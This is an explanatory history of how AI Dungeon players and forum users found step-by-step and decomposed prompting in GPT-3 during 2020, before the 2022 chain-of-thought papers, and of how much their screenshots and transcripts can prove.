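# How hobbyists found step-by-step prompting in GPT-3 before the chain-of-thought papers

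## GPT-3 in 2020: how it was tested and who could use it

GPT-3 is a language model that OpenAI described in a research paper in May 2020. It has 175 billion parameters, the numbers a neural network adjusts during training, and was the largest language model at the time. Step-by-step prompting means giving such a model a text that leads it to write out intermediate steps before its final answer. In July 2020, players of the text game AI Dungeon and other hobbyists found that GPT-3 solved arithmetic and logic problems better this way. The technique became famous only in 2022. That January, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google named it "chain of thought", and in May Takeshi Kojima and colleagues showed that adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" could be enough to produce it. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021, since revised) introduces the technique through those two papers.

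The eighteen months between the hobbyists' posts and the first of the chain-of-thought papers matter to anyone who tests AI systems, because GPT-3 could do something under one kind of prompt that it did not do under the usual kind. Researchers now call this a latent capability, and the search for prompts or procedures that bring out such abilities is called elicitation. Understanding the early cases requires knowing how GPT-3 produces an answer, how OpenAI had measured its abilities, and how people outside the company got access to it.

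### How GPT-3 produces an answer

GPT-3 continues text. Given any passage, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and averages about 0.7 words in English. A program picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the passage and runs the model again on the longer text. The text the user supplies is called the prompt, and the text the model adds is called the completion.

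The GPT-3 of 2020 was a base model, trained only to predict text. OpenAI had trained it on about 300 billion tokens but had not yet trained it to follow instructions. Given only a question, a base model may answer it, or may continue with more questions if the text looks like the start of an exam. Users therefore had to write text whose most natural continuation was the output they wanted.

Solved examples are one way to do that. Take this prompt, in the format that OpenAI used for its own tests:

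> Q: What is 48 plus 76? A: 124. Q: What is 31 plus 25? A:

The pattern makes a number the likely continuation, and if the model can add, that number is likely to be 56. Without the first question and its answer, the prompt would be a zero-shot prompt, which contains the task and no examples. A prompt with several solved examples is a few-shot prompt. The examples do not change the model's parameters, and they affect its output only while they remain in the text.

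GPT-3 has 96 layers of computation, and the text goes through all of them once for every new token. The model can't use more layers for a harder question, so "2 plus 2" and "37 times 48" get the same number before the next token appears. A person would work out the second problem in parts: 37 times 40 is 1,480, 37 times 8 is 296, and together they make 1,776. If the prompt ends in "A:" and the examples have all put a number straight after it, GPT-3 has no room to write those parts down. It has to produce the first token of the answer, which may cover two or three digits, in a single pass. *Misc. GPT-3 Information*, a collection of notes on the code-sharing site GitHub, quotes the pseudonymous blogger Gwern on this limit: GPT-3 "can only solve tasks which fit within one 'step' or forward pass". Writing out the steps gets around this limit by spreading the work over many passes.

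Not every later model shares this design. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a TechCrunch report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", which lets a model repeat some of its internal computation before it writes anything. In 2020, GPT-3 users could give the model extra working space only in the text.

### The arithmetic tests in the GPT-3 paper

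*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, includes ten arithmetic tests. For each test, the researchers generated 2,000 random problems and gave them to the model in plain words, in the question-and-answer format shown above. In the few-shot version, 50 solved problems came before the new one. Each solved problem showed only the question and the answer, with no working, and a response counted as correct only if the final number was exactly right.

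Eight of the tests covered addition and subtraction with numbers of two to five digits. Another covered two-digit multiplication. The last, which the researchers called one-digit composite, combined three single-digit numbers in two operations, as in 9*(7+5). *A survey on GPT-3* (2022) sets out the scores side by side:

| Problem type | Zero-shot (% correct) | Few-shot (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
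| Two-digit addition | 76.9 | 100.0 |
| Two-digit subtraction | 58.0 | 98.9 |
| Three-digit addition | 34.2 | 80.4 |
| Three-digit subtraction | 48.3 | 94.2 |
| Four-digit addition | 4.0 | 25.5 |
| Four-digit subtraction | 7.5 | 26.8 |
| Five-digit addition | 0.65 | 9.3 |
| Five-digit subtraction | 0.8 | 9.9 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 19.8 | 29.2 |
| One-digit composite | 9.75 | 21.3 |

(The running text of the GPT-3 paper gives 80.2% for three-digit addition where its tables have 80.4%.)

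GPT-3's accuracy fell steeply as the numbers grew. With examples in the prompt, it solved all 2,000 two-digit addition problems correctly, but only about a quarter of the four-digit ones and fewer than a tenth of the five-digit ones. The examples improved accuracy in every case. They helped most with three-digit numbers, raising both the addition and subtraction scores by about 46 percentage points, and helped much less with multiplication.

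GPT-3 solved only 21.3% of the composite problems, even after 50 examples. These problems used the smallest numbers in the whole set, and a schoolchild can do them, but unlike the easy additions, they require finishing one operation before starting the other. Brown and colleagues took the score as a sign that the model had some robustness beyond single operations, which was a fair reading given how badly earlier models did at arithmetic. The score also fits another explanation, that GPT-3 could do each operation but lacked the room to do both before answering. The test could not separate these explanations because it never let the model show its working.

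Brown and colleagues checked whether GPT-3 had memorised its arithmetic answers. They searched the training data for their three-digit problems and found matches for 17 of 2,000 additions and 2 of 2,000 subtractions, far too few to explain the scores. They also found that wrong answers often involved slips such as failing to carry a 1, a mistake that recalling answers from a table would not produce. The 2020 paper therefore already contained evidence that GPT-3 was in some sense calculating, and sometimes making errors partway through.

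### Word in Context

Word in Context, one of the paper's language tests, also comes up in the hobbyists' story. It belongs to SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests that researchers used widely at the time. Each item gives two sentences that share a word, and the model has to decide whether the word has the same sense in both. The answer would be no for "bank" in a sentence about a river and "bank" in a sentence about a loan. Guessing would get half of the items right on average.

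GPT-3 scored 49.4% with 32 solved examples in the prompt, while the best models trained specifically for SuperGLUE reached 76.1%. As in the arithmetic tests, the prompt ended where the answer belonged, so the model had to answer yes or no immediately.

Brown and colleagues, who had built GPT-3, tried a number of different phrasings, and none produced a strong result. They concluded that the model appeared to be weak at tasks that involve comparing two sentences or snippets of text. After those attempts, it was reasonable for a reader in the summer of 2020 to believe them.

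### Who had access

On 11 June 2020, OpenAI offered access to GPT-3 through an online service with a "text in, text out" interface, rather than releasing the model for download (OpenAI, 2020, *OpenAI API*). Users could send almost any prompt and get a completion back, but the service opened as a private beta and they had to apply first. OpenAI said it chose a hosted service because selling access would pay for research, few organisations could afford to run so large a model themselves, and it could cut off people who misused the model.

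In July, MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI's new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good—and completely mindless* described OpenAI as "drip-feeding" the software to selected applicants. OpenAI had received tens of thousands of applications by 22 September, according to *OpenAI licenses GPT-3 technology to Microsoft* (OpenAI, 2020). It kept a waiting list until November 2021.

AI Dungeon offered a way around it. In this text adventure, the player types what a character does or says, and a language model writes what happens next. Nick Walton built the first version at a hackathon while he was a university student. A later version, which ran on OpenAI's older and much smaller GPT-2, came out in December 2019 and had more than a million players by mid-February. In July 2020, Walton's company, Latitude, added a setting named Dragon. According to the company's announcement on the AI Dungeon blog,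 Dragon ran on a GPT-3 model that Latitude had trained further on data from the game.

Latitude limited Dragon to paying members because the model was expensive to run, as it later explained in AI Dungeon's *Why is the Dragon model only available to Premium users?* But new members could try the paid version free for a week. In the blog post *GPT-3 space opera* (2020), Kaj Sotala described signing up for the trial, switching on Dragon in the settings, and playing. This was the obvious route for anyone who was curious about GPT-3 but had no invitation from OpenAI. One user told Walton that summer that demonstrations made in AI Dungeon outnumbered those from the official service.

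People testing GPT-3 through AI Dungeon could easily be wrong about which model they were using. *GPT-3*, a blog post dated 23 July 2020, describes putting test questions to the game, being unimpressed, and learning only afterwards that it used a mixture of GPT-2 and GPT-3 unless the player selected Dragon.

Even with Dragon on, players were not using plain GPT-3. On 2 August, Walton warned on Twitter that the game was "a poor test of GPT-3's abilities in general" (nickwalton00, 2020). When a player started a game from a custom prompt, GPT-2 wrote the first continuation. Latitude did this to stop people from using the game as a back door to OpenAI's service. The model that wrote the rest had extra training on text adventures. The game also blocked certain tokens, trimmed unfinished sentences and sent the model only the last 1,000 or so tokens of the story, about half of what GPT-3 could take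 in.

These details affect how strong an AI Dungeon transcript is as evidence. A wrong answer might have come from GPT-2, or from a model that no longer had access to the start of the conversation. Players could also delete text they did not like and ask for another attempt. Sotala mentions cutting lines from the end of the game's replies and telling it to write more. A transcript with a correct solution is decent evidence that the model could produce one, but poor evidence of how often it would, unless the player reported how many tries it took.

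When a player typed a line of speech, the game rewrote it as part of the story ("You say 'hello, captain'") and the model wrote the reply, so players usually asked Dragon a question by asking a character in the story.

### Who the hobbyists were

"Hobbyist" here loosely covers players of AI Dungeon, users of discussion forums, bloggers and volunteers in online research groups. Some of them worked for start-ups, and some knew a great deal about machine learning. Gwern (2020), for example, was running experiments through OpenAI's official service by early July. These people all tried things out of curiosity and reported them in posts, screenshots and comment threads, usually within days and almost never with a count of successes and failures. This informal reporting made their findings easy for researchers to overlook.

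### Timeline, May 2020 to May 2022

- 28 May 2020: Brown and colleagues post the GPT-3 paper.
- 11 June 2020: OpenAI announces its online service and starts a private beta.
- July 2020: Latitude releases Dragon. Players of AI Dungeon get it to solve mathematics problems step by step.
- 17 July 2020: Gwern reminds GPT-3 users that sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not its absence.
- Summer 2020: users of the forum LessWrong discuss splitting problems into parts for GPT-3, among other places in the thread *You can probably amplify GPT3 directly*.
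- 2 August 2020: Walton explains how AI Dungeon differs from plain GPT-3.
- 22 September 2020: OpenAI licenses GPT-3 to Microsoft.
- February 2021: Laria Reynolds and Kyle McDonell post a paper on "prompt programming", which grew out of this kind of experimentation.
- 18 November 2021: OpenAI (2021) removes the waiting list for developers in supported countries.
- End of November 2021: Maxwell Nye and colleagues post a paper on training models to write intermediate steps to a "scratchpad".
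- January 2022: Wei and colleagues post the chain-of-thought paper.
- May 2022: Kojima and colleagues post the paper on "Let's think step by step".

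## AI Dungeon players ask fictional characters to do mathematics, July 2020

Some of the earliest known cases of step-by-step prompting in GPT-3 come from 4chan, a mostly anonymous discussion site. In 2020, AI Dungeon players had a thread called "aidg" on /vg/, the site's board for long-running threads about particular video games. Some of them gave mathematics problems to the characters in their stories. They found that Dragon, the game's GPT-3 setting, could solve problems it usually got wrong if the character explained the solution step by step.

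### Holo and Lilly

Much of what survives from these threads is in the blogger Gwern Branwen's online archive. Its *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory* lists three anonymous 4chan items from 2020. In one, a player talks to Holo, a harvest deity known as the "wise wolf" in the Japanese novel series *Spice and Wolf*. Another is a screenshot of an arithmetic problem in a story about Lilly, a pupil in *Katawa Shoujo*, a romance game set in a school for disabled teenagers. The third collects more early examples.

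According to Lara Translate's *The Strange Origin of AI's 'Reasoning' Abilities*, a summary of a 2026 Atlantic article, the players asked a character to solve a problem and "explain it step by step". The model solved it while staying in character.

In the game this took a few moves. The player wrote an opening that put the character in the scene, let the game continue it, and then typed a line of speech. An invented example shows the form of such a line once the game had rewritten it:

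> You say "Holo, a merchant buys 14 sacks of wheat at 23 silver coins each. What does he owe? Explain it step by step."

Holo can then work out that ten sacks cost 230 coins together and the other four cost 92, which leaves an easy addition to get 322.

According to *NN Inner Monologue* (Gwern, 2021), players noticed that Dragon failed most simple arithmetic problems such as multiplication, in line with OpenAI's own tests, but that they could coax it to a solution by setting up a dialogue with a character. The player gets a turn after each of the character's lines and can use it to point out a slip or suggest the next step. A solution that took several exchanges is therefore evidence of what GPT-3 could do with a patient player's help, which may be more than it could do alone after a single request.

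### kleptid's posts of 17 July

On 17 July 2020 the Twitter user kleptid posted two similar experiments, also run through AI Dungeon. Dialogue again led the model to break mathematics problems into steps, and kleptid went further by giving it a procedure to follow. In the second post, kleptid reported that teaching GPT-3 to check answers with a brute-force "for loop" also seemed to work.

In programming, a for loop repeats an action for each value in a series. To find the number that gives 19 when multiplied by 3 and increased by 4, someone who knows algebra would subtract 4 from 19 and divide by 3. The brute-force method is to try 1, which gives 7, then 2, which gives 10, and so on until 5 gives 19.

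This suits a model like GPT-3 quite well because every check is a small sum, the result stays in the text, and the next number to try is obvious. But Dragon received only the last 1,000 or so tokens of the story, so a search through a hundred candidates would probably have been long enough to push the question out of the model's input.

The player also shares the credit for such a solution, because the player supplied the method and the model carried it out. Carrying out a method is a smaller achievement than finding one, but it was still more than GPT-3 had seemed able to do in tests that asked only for the answer.

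### What the fiction did

GPT-3 learned to continue published text, in which people seldom show their working. In a quiz or an answer key, the result normally comes right after the sum. In *NN Inner Monologue*, Gwern speculates that written-out steps were so rare in the training text that GPT-3 by default went straight to an answer, without enough computation to work it out. OpenAI's arithmetic tests can only have strengthened this tendency, since all 50 examples in the prompt put the answer right after the question.

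A story changes what text is likely to come next. If a wise old wolf has just agreed to explain a calculation to her companion, most writers would follow with an explanation rather than a lone number. Such a scene makes the model likely to write out the arithmetic, even though the player has not taught it any. AI Dungeon players had little choice but to have a character do the sum, because the game turned whatever they typed into part of a story.

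GPT-3 users outside the game also wrote characters. *Misc. GPT-3 Information* includes several of their opening lines. One sends the reader to an "all-knowing Oracle who answers questions with depth and precision", and another introduces an AI assistant as "helpful, creative, clever, and very friendly". Users hoped that a clever character's most likely answer would be a better answer. This claim is separate from the one about explanations, and there is less evidence for it.

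One AI Dungeon player wanted to know whether the game could balance parentheses (close every bracket that had been opened). The player offered characters $1,000 to take lessons in it and looked for ones who were good at mathematics. The characters performed badly even when the story described them as mathematicians. Often they gave no answer, and the game just narrated that Bob had written the answer on the blackboard and that it was correct. When the player asked Bob how many letters there are in "apple", Bob said six, and the game then had the player nod and hand over the money. The player got better results in the game's cyberpunk setting by having the protagonist read about how to balance parentheses.

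Some of those replies may have come from GPT-2, so they are a poor guide to what Dragon could do. They still illustrate a weakness of the method. In a story about a pupil who earns a prize, the likely next event is that the pupil succeeds, and the text can continue without a right answer. Experienced players tried to avoid this by changing the story's setup. One recommended an opening in which a programmer sits with a computer that answers questions, in a doorless room that nobody enters or leaves. With no one to interrupt, there were fewer ways for the story to turn into an adventure.

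Holo was probably useful more because she was explaining than because she was wise. Teaching somebody requires going through the steps, which a merely brilliant character could skip by just announcing the result.

### blixt's "internal monologue"

If the explanation was what mattered, users should have been able to get it without a story. Later in 2020, a user called blixt did something close to this and described it on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers. blixt had access to OpenAI's own interface, so the results come from plain GPT-3, not Dragon.

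blixt wrote a few-shot prompt of questions and answers by hand, beginning each answer with a thought in parentheses. blixt then typed only questions, and GPT-3 followed the pattern, writing a thought and then an answer. blixt called the thought an internal monologue and found that it made an accurate answer more likely.

The format worked well on questions that contained a false assumption. When asked why Bill Gates became the first president of the United States, GPT-3 wrote in parentheses that the first president was George Washington, and then answered that Gates wasn't president. A model that has to answer immediately can easily accept the premise and invent a reason, but here the correction was already in the text when the answer began.

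In other cases the monologue added very little. When asked which film has a character called Neo, GPT-3 named *The Matrix* inside the parentheses and repeated it outside them. Most of blixt's questions were about general knowledge or common sense and needed one step at most, so they hardly test whether writing out steps helps with calculation.

blixt also published a failure. The riddle "What has a head, a tail, is brown, and has no legs?" has the answer "a cent". GPT-3 assumed that the question was about an animal, remarked that it did not know what "no legs" meant, and guessed a dog. Someone in the thread, apparently blixt, then ran the riddle many more times and posted seven of the results. They included a fish, a coffee cup and several complaints that the question made no sense, and none was right. Writing down a thought did not help when the first thought set off in the wrong direction,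 because everything after it had to continue from there.

Another user combined the format with fiction by staging the interview from the film *Blade Runner* that is meant to tell androids from humans. The user wrote opening answers in which an android privately plans how to pass. GPT-3 then wrote more private thoughts for the android, although it left out the parentheses in the first answer. Asked why it was not helping an overturned tortoise, the android reflected that the right answer was mercy, refused to give its examiners the satisfaction, and replied "Indifference." The monologue did affect the answer, but it led to one that suited the character. Working written for a patient teacher will therefore tend to lead to the correct sum, while working written for a resentful android may not.

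One reader of blixt's posts pointed out that the reasoning could only influence the answer if it came first, and suggested measuring accuracy with the order reversed. Another proposed a test on CommonsenseQA, a standard set of common-sense questions. No such comparison backed blixt's examples, so the claim of better accuracy rested on blixt's impression from using the method a lot.

### How much the screenshots can support

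In all the cases from that July, players posted screenshots of runs they found interesting and kept no count of failures. Few were as frank as the Twitter user who shared some striking true and false answers from the game on 28 July and added that these were the most sensational ones and that the game gave the opposite answers just as often.

Still, correct working is better evidence than a correct answer alone, because a model that guesses will sometimes get the right total but is much less likely to get a series of correct intermediate results leading to it. The behaviour also appeared with different characters and users, and a related format worked on OpenAI's own service, without the game's hidden adjustments. Someone could have faked an anonymous screenshot, but there is little reason to suspect this because the effect later proved very easy to reproduce.

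The posts are therefore good evidence that GPT-3 could sometimes solve a problem step by step when it failed to solve it in a single step, but they aren't enough to measure how much the steps improved its accuracy.

### What can be dated

Two Twitter posts by kleptid have the firmest dates. Twitter's post numbers encode the time of posting, and the numbers given for these posts in the *'inner monologue (AI)' directory* correspond to 10:15 and 12:12 UTC on 17 July 2020. blixt's comment is presumably later, because it appears above them in the directory, which runs from newest to oldest.

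The 4chan threads are harder to date. Gwern lists them below kleptid's posts, which suggests that he dates them to the same day or earlier. This is fairly weak evidence, because he might also have put items at the bottom of the 2020 entries when he knew only their year. The threads can't be older than Dragon, which was released in July. Mind Matters' *AI-written Scenario for Dungeons & Dragons Is Actually Quite Good* (2020), published that month, quotes Nick Walton's announcement of the release.

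If the players were using Dragon and the order in the directory is right, the threads date from the first seventeen days of July. It is reasonable to date them to July 2020, but not to give an exact day or to say confidently that the 4chan players were ahead of kleptid. It is also unclear whether kleptid had seen their threads or found the idea independently.

For almost six years, the story was known mainly to people who followed GPT-3 closely. In April 2026, The Atlantic brought it to a wider audience with *How 4chan Gamers Accidentally Invented AI 'Reasoning'*, in which staff writer Alex Reisner argued that the AI industry had copied the players' trick. A comment on the LessWrong thread *You can probably amplify GPT3 directly* now links to the article, and Gwern's directory lists it. The article also dates the discovery to July 2020, but it may draw on the same screenshots, so its agreement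 with Gwern should not count as fully independent confirmation.

Several retellings, apparently machine-written, get the dates wrong. Nolan, in *4chan Users Discovered Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Before Google Did*, dates the players to 2022 and Google's chain-of-thought paper to January 2024, both two years late. One page on the website AI Prompt Packs dates both the players and Google's researchers to 2022, while another dates the players to 2022 and Google to 2023. Google's paper actually came out in January 2022, so a reader who checked only that date would conclude that the players came after the researchers, or at best in the same month.

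## LessWrong users split problems into parts, summer 2020

The 4chan players and kleptid worked through each problem in a single conversation, but Zachary Robertson, a user of the rationality and artificial intelligence forum LessWrong, divided a problem between two. In *You can probably amplify GPT3 directly*, he had one copy of AI Dungeon split up a list of numbers while another added them, and he passed the results between them by hand. Researchers now use the term decomposition for splitting a problem into smaller ones that the model answers one at a time.

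The post probably dates from the second half of July 2020 or soon after, because the *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory* lists it just after kleptid's posts of 17 July. Around the same time, another LessWrong user described three more general ways to get better answers from GPT-3.

### Amplification

Robertson used "amplify" to mean calling a solver many times on small pieces of a problem and combining the results to do what a single call can't. LessWrong users knew the word from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had proposed building strong AI systems out of many calls to weaker ones. Robertson wrote that his idea was not original, but that he knew of no earlier implementation with GPT-3.

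His example was adding up a list by recursion, which means solving a problem by reducing it to a smaller version of itself. Call the first item of a list its head and everything after it the tail. With a running total r, the method needs two rules:

- If the list is empty, the answer is r.
- Otherwise, add the head to r and apply the same rules to the tail.

Each round requires finding the head, finding the tail and doing one addition. These steps don't get harder as the list gets longer, except that the addition involves a larger total, so a solver that can only do small steps can in principle work through a long list.

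Robertson suggested that combined instances of GPT-3 could compute any primitive recursive function. Roughly, these are the functions a program can compute using only loops whose number of repetitions is known before they start, including nearly all everyday arithmetic. The suggestion is sound in theory if each small step is reliable and something keeps track of the intermediate results. Robertson's only evidence was one short list, and he described the whole thing as a slow toy example.

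### Getting a plan out of GPT-3

Robertson wanted GPT-3 to propose the method before it added anything. He asked how to sum the items in a list recursively and told it the answer had two steps. GPT-3 answered that one should take the item from the first step, put it into the second, and repeat until no items were left.

This was too vague to use, so Robertson asked for more detail on the first step. GPT-3's reply described it as the "base case", the programmer's term for the point where a recursion stops, and gave it as an empty list. Robertson asked whether he should then take an item from an empty list, and the reply was yes. When he asked how, the reply was that it couldn't be done and that the program would crash.

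Robertson asked for a new explanation. This time GPT-3 described a variable named "result" that starts at zero and changes as the program goes through the list. Robertson thought this was good, and a running total is the right idea, but the description does not work as written. The program would add "result" to itself at every item, which leaves it at zero, and then add "the number in our list" at the end, as if there were only one. Robertson knew what the algorithm should be, so he could follow the idea despite the mistake.

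The next problem was how to get an item out of the list. GPT-3 suggested splitting the list in half. Robertson objected that the halves would grow with the list and that GPT-3's memory was "not fantastic", so it suggested thirds, which he thought was worse. He reminded it that he needed only one item at a time. GPT-3 then vaguely mentioned going through the list from 0 to the end. Robertson asked whether that meant splitting off the item at index zero, the first item, and it replied "Exactly!"

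Robertson therefore mostly supplied the step that made the method workable. GPT-3 agreed to it, but that means little because it had agreed just as readily to take an item from an empty list. GPT-3 contributed the running total and identified a contradiction when he asked about it directly, but someone had to separate its good suggestions from its bad ones.

### Two instances and one full run

Robertson first asked GPT-3 to do a whole round at once, which meant taking the first digit off the list, adding it to the result, and returning both the result and the rest of the list. GPT-3 generated a reply that it could, the start of a first try, and then the line "Hmm, something happened. What?"

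GPT-3 did better with smaller requests. Given the list 7, 4, 9, it gave 7 as the first digit and 4, 9 as the tail. Given 4, 1, 9, it wrote that it could not find a tail. It then continued the dialogue on its own, defined the tail as everything but the first item, and produced the right answer. Robertson's rule was to cut the text off at the end of an answer, but he allowed himself to reuse a question GPT-3 had written if he thought it was good.

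He then set up two instances, each with its own text. The first worked from a pattern of plain statements, such as "The first digit of ['4', '3', '2'] is 4", followed by the list with that digit removed. He found this worked very well, better than continuing from the long planning conversation. The second instance worked from questions and answers. Each question gave the total so far and the new head, and each answer repeated both numbers before adding them, as in "The result is 16 plus 5 which is 21."

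The full run in the post uses the list 9, 3, 4, 5:

| Round | List given to the first instance | Head | Tail | Addition by the second instance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9, 3, 4, 5 | 9 | 3, 4, 5 | 0 + 9 = 9 |
| 2 | 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 4, 5 | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| 3 | 4, 5 | 4 | 5 | 12 + 4 = 16 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | (empty) | 16 + 5 = 21 |

Robertson supplied the starting list and the questions, and GPT-3 answered with the heads, the sums and the tails it had to name. Between rounds, Robertson copied each tail into the next request to the first instance, and each head and total into the next request to the second. He also decided when to stop.

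He re-rolled twice in this run, meaning he discarded GPT-3's text and had it generate a new one. Both re-rolls were for non-answers, though he does not say in which rounds. This is milder help than re-rolling wrong answers, because anyone can see that a reply contains no number without knowing the right one.

The run needed at least eight correct replies in a row. If each reply were correct 95% of the time, independently of the others, all eight would be correct about 66% of the time (0.95^8). At 99% each, all eight would be correct about 92% of the time. Splitting a problem makes each step easier but adds more places to fail, so it helps only when the small steps are much more reliable than the whole problem.

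There was reason to expect that splitting the problem would help GPT-3. In OpenAI's tests, it had done far better on two-digit addition than on problems that combined three single-digit numbers, and Robertson's list has four. But he did not report how Dragon did when it had to give the total of 9, 3, 4 and 5 straight away, so we can't tell from his run how much the splitting helped.

### Where the additions failed

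The second instance needed some correction before it could do its job. It added 0 and 9 correctly, then 9 and 1, but gave 0 plus 4 as 5. Robertson wrote that it was off by one and asked again, and it answered 4.

The model was good at small additions, so such an easy mistake is odd. It may have been chance. Robertson left the game's temperature, which controls how often the model picks a less likely token, at its default, so an unlikely wrong digit would occasionally come up.

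Larger numbers caused more serious trouble. When Robertson gave the instance a total of 455 and a head of 38, it wrote another question of the same kind instead of answering. In an earlier session, GPT-3 had answered the same sum with 483 and added that it had remembered to carry this time, but it had not. The correct answer is 493 because, as Robertson explained, 5 and 8 make 13, so a 1 goes into the tens column.

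The transcript continues with two correct sums that do need carrying, 278 plus 56 and 245 plus 76. The next sum, 115 plus 23, needs no carrying, but GPT-3 wrote that 1 plus 2 is 3, that it had to carry the 1, and that the sum should be 1241. The right answer is 138. Robertson concluded that GPT-3 had almost learned to carry and then "over-fit", meaning it had picked up carrying from a few examples and applied it where it wasn't needed.

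These errors resembled those Brown and colleagues had found in their own tests, where GPT-3 often failed to carry a 1. They also show a limit of Robertson's decomposition. He had split the list into single numbers but not the addition into digits, so a sum such as 455 plus 38 was still one large step. His corrections told GPT-3 to carry but gave it no fixed layout for doing so. MIT CSAIL's *Notes on Teaching GPT-3 Adding Numbers* later used such a layout with a newer version of the model, in templates that write out the addition step by step.

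### Drafts, plans and critics

Robertson had worked on one problem in detail, while oceaninthemiddleofanisland's comment *How far away is this from being implementable?* described methods for many kinds of problem. The comment began as a reply about why GPT-3 was so bad at rhyming. The user had been testing GPT-3 through AI Dungeon, so the comment dates from July 2020 or later.

The explanation was that GPT-3 cannot go back and change what it has written. A poet who wants to end a line with "orange" can notice that almost nothing rhymes with it and rewrite the line, but GPT-3 cannot remove the word once it has written it. By this account, the model should do worst on tasks that leave little room for error and in which early words depend on later ones.

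The comment's example of a task with little room for error, 83 × 42, also illustrates the second difficulty. A person would work out 83 × 40 = 3,320 and 83 × 2 = 166, then add them to get 3,486. GPT-3 writes numbers from left to right, so if it must answer immediately, it has to write the "34" before writing either of the products that determine it.

The model's inability to revise is a separate limit from its fixed number of layers. Both are reasons to expect written steps to help with 83 × 42, but only the inability to revise is a reason to let the model write a bad answer first and then try again.

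oceaninthemiddleofanisland grouped the remedies into three strategies. The first was to give GPT-3 several drafts, or to break the problem into smaller steps. This had worked for Boolean logic (problems about combinations of true and false statements), for algebraic equations and for simple arithmetic, where the model could guess an answer and check it, much as kleptid's for loop did. It also worked for translating Chinese poems, with a rough English version first and a better one second.

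The most elaborate case was a program to turn text into Pig Latin, a children's code in which "string" becomes "ingstray". The user first asked GPT-3 for five possible strategies, then had it select the most plausible one. After GPT-3 attempted the program, the user told it that it had made several mistakes in structure, syntax and interpretation, had it list what they might be, and told it to try again. The user could repeat this until the conversation no longer fitted in the model's input. The final program did not always work, but the user found it much better than the result of a single request.

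The second strategy was to make GPT-3 plan explicitly. For an article, it would write a vague summary, then a fuller one, then the main points in order. For a translation, it would first list the errors a translator might make and the choices available in each line. For code, it would discuss the requirements and describe the program in ordinary English before writing any code. Regularly summarizing the discussion also helped with AI Dungeon's short memory, because the summary could stay in the model's input after the original text had dropped out.

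The third was to simulate several people. A single author usually tries to stay consistent with what they have already written, so when GPT-3 continues a text by one author, an early mistake tends to survive and lead to others. In a conversation, a second speaker can naturally object. The user recommended adding a critic who interrupts after every line or paragraph and, if necessary, another critic to criticise the first. The criticism had to be constructive, because GPT-3 could also write empty and petty objections.

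This was a sensible answer to the problem blixt later had with the riddle about the cent, where GPT-3 settled on an animal in its first thought and could not abandon it. A critic gives the text a plausible way to change direction, but the new direction may still be wrong, and a critic produced by the same model may well miss the same error.

In the comments under his own post, Robertson similarly wrote that criticising seemed much easier than generating and that he was "cautiously optimistic" about having GPT-3 instances check output. His slides, *GPT3* (Robertson, 2020), list "chaining", which means breaking questions up, and "self-evaluation" as techniques for writing prompts. They also mention GPT-3 "boosting", a term borrowed from machine learning, where it means combining many weak predictors into a strong one.

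oceaninthemiddleofanisland claimed that the three strategies together tended to "vastly improve performance" on the hardest kinds of task. The comment contains no transcripts or counts to support this, so it is best read as the impression of someone who had spent many hours with the model. The author did report failures, including a series of attempts at rhyme, which makes the successes somewhat more believable. Several of the ideas have also lasted. OpenAI's *Techniques to improve reliability*, a later guide for developers, recommends splitting complex tasks into simpler ones, and generating many outputs and having the model choose the best.

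### The reader who got a different answer

Robertson was fairly confident that any patient person with an hour to spare could reproduce his results. At least one reader tried and could not. With Dragon switched on, the reader started a new game with a custom prompt and pasted in Robertson's opening question as a line of speech. The model, which may not have been GPT-3, replied that it first needed to count the items and then find out which was on top, and suggested using a function called "recursive_sum()". The reader had also tried examples from a Reddit collection of impressive GPT-3 outputs, with disappointing results. After being asked to translate something into French or Romanian, the game sometimes translated later prompts too.

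Robertson replied that the question should start with "Q:" and be followed by "A:", and that he cut the text off after each answer. He added that nobody was likely to get exactly his results without copying his saved games, and that the reader had perhaps given up too quickly. He said that a user could answer GPT-3, give it more information and teach it, and that it was not a matter of "it works" or "it doesn't work".

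This argument has some merit. Robertson's first answer from the game was not much better than the reader's, and he got his result only after a long exchange. But a method that allows unlimited teaching is hard to prove wrong, because any failure can be blamed on too little teaching. A fair test would need to specify in advance how much help was allowed.

The game itself may have been the main reason for the difference. oceaninthemiddleofanisland found that a custom prompt gave the player Griffin, the weaker free model, and that editing one of the game's standard openings avoided this. Walton said that GPT-2 wrote only the first continuation of a custom prompt. The reader had used a custom prompt and quoted only the first continuation, so on either account the answer probably did not come from GPT-3.

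A player could not easily have noticed that they were using Griffin. oceaninthemiddleofanisland once used it by accident for a whole day after a subscription ran out, and did not realise because its Indonesian was still quite good. The failed attempt is therefore weak evidence against Robertson's result.

### How much of the work the human did

One commenter on Robertson's post argued that the GPT-3 examples that spread furthest would be those in which the human had done much of the work in the prompt and this was hardest to see, because such examples make the model look most impressive. The commenter thought that only a little of this was happening in Robertson's case. Another reader accepted that such examples would continue to be favored but expected people to have to do less of the work over time.

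Robertson contributed more than "a little" if one counts the design. He chose recursion, rejected splitting into halves or thirds, proposed removing the first item, and divided the job between two instances. He wrote the patterns each instance followed and corrected the second one when it went wrong. He said that finding the right prompts was not trivial and that he had almost quit several times.

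During the full run he did much less. A short computer program could have copied each tail and total from one place to another, stopped when the list was empty, and asked again whenever a reply contained no number. GPT-3 read the list and did the addition. The run is therefore decent evidence that GPT-3 could carry out the steps of a procedure, but poor evidence that it could have found the procedure or kept track of it without help.

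Anyone able to write the copying program could have had it add up the numbers too, so adding up Robertson's list did not need GPT-3. The example matters only if the same arrangement works for steps that ordinary programs cannot do, such as judging whether a paragraph answers a question, and he did not test any of those.

In the Pig Latin case, GPT-3 itself proposed the strategies, chose one and wrote the program. The user complained about mistakes without saying what they were, in words that would have suited almost any failed program. Unlike Robertson's remark that 8 plus 5 is 13, the complaint gave away none of the answer. The human still supplied the idea of planning, criticising and retrying, but could reuse it on a new problem without solving that problem first. Results were less reliable when the human supplied less, and the program did not always run.

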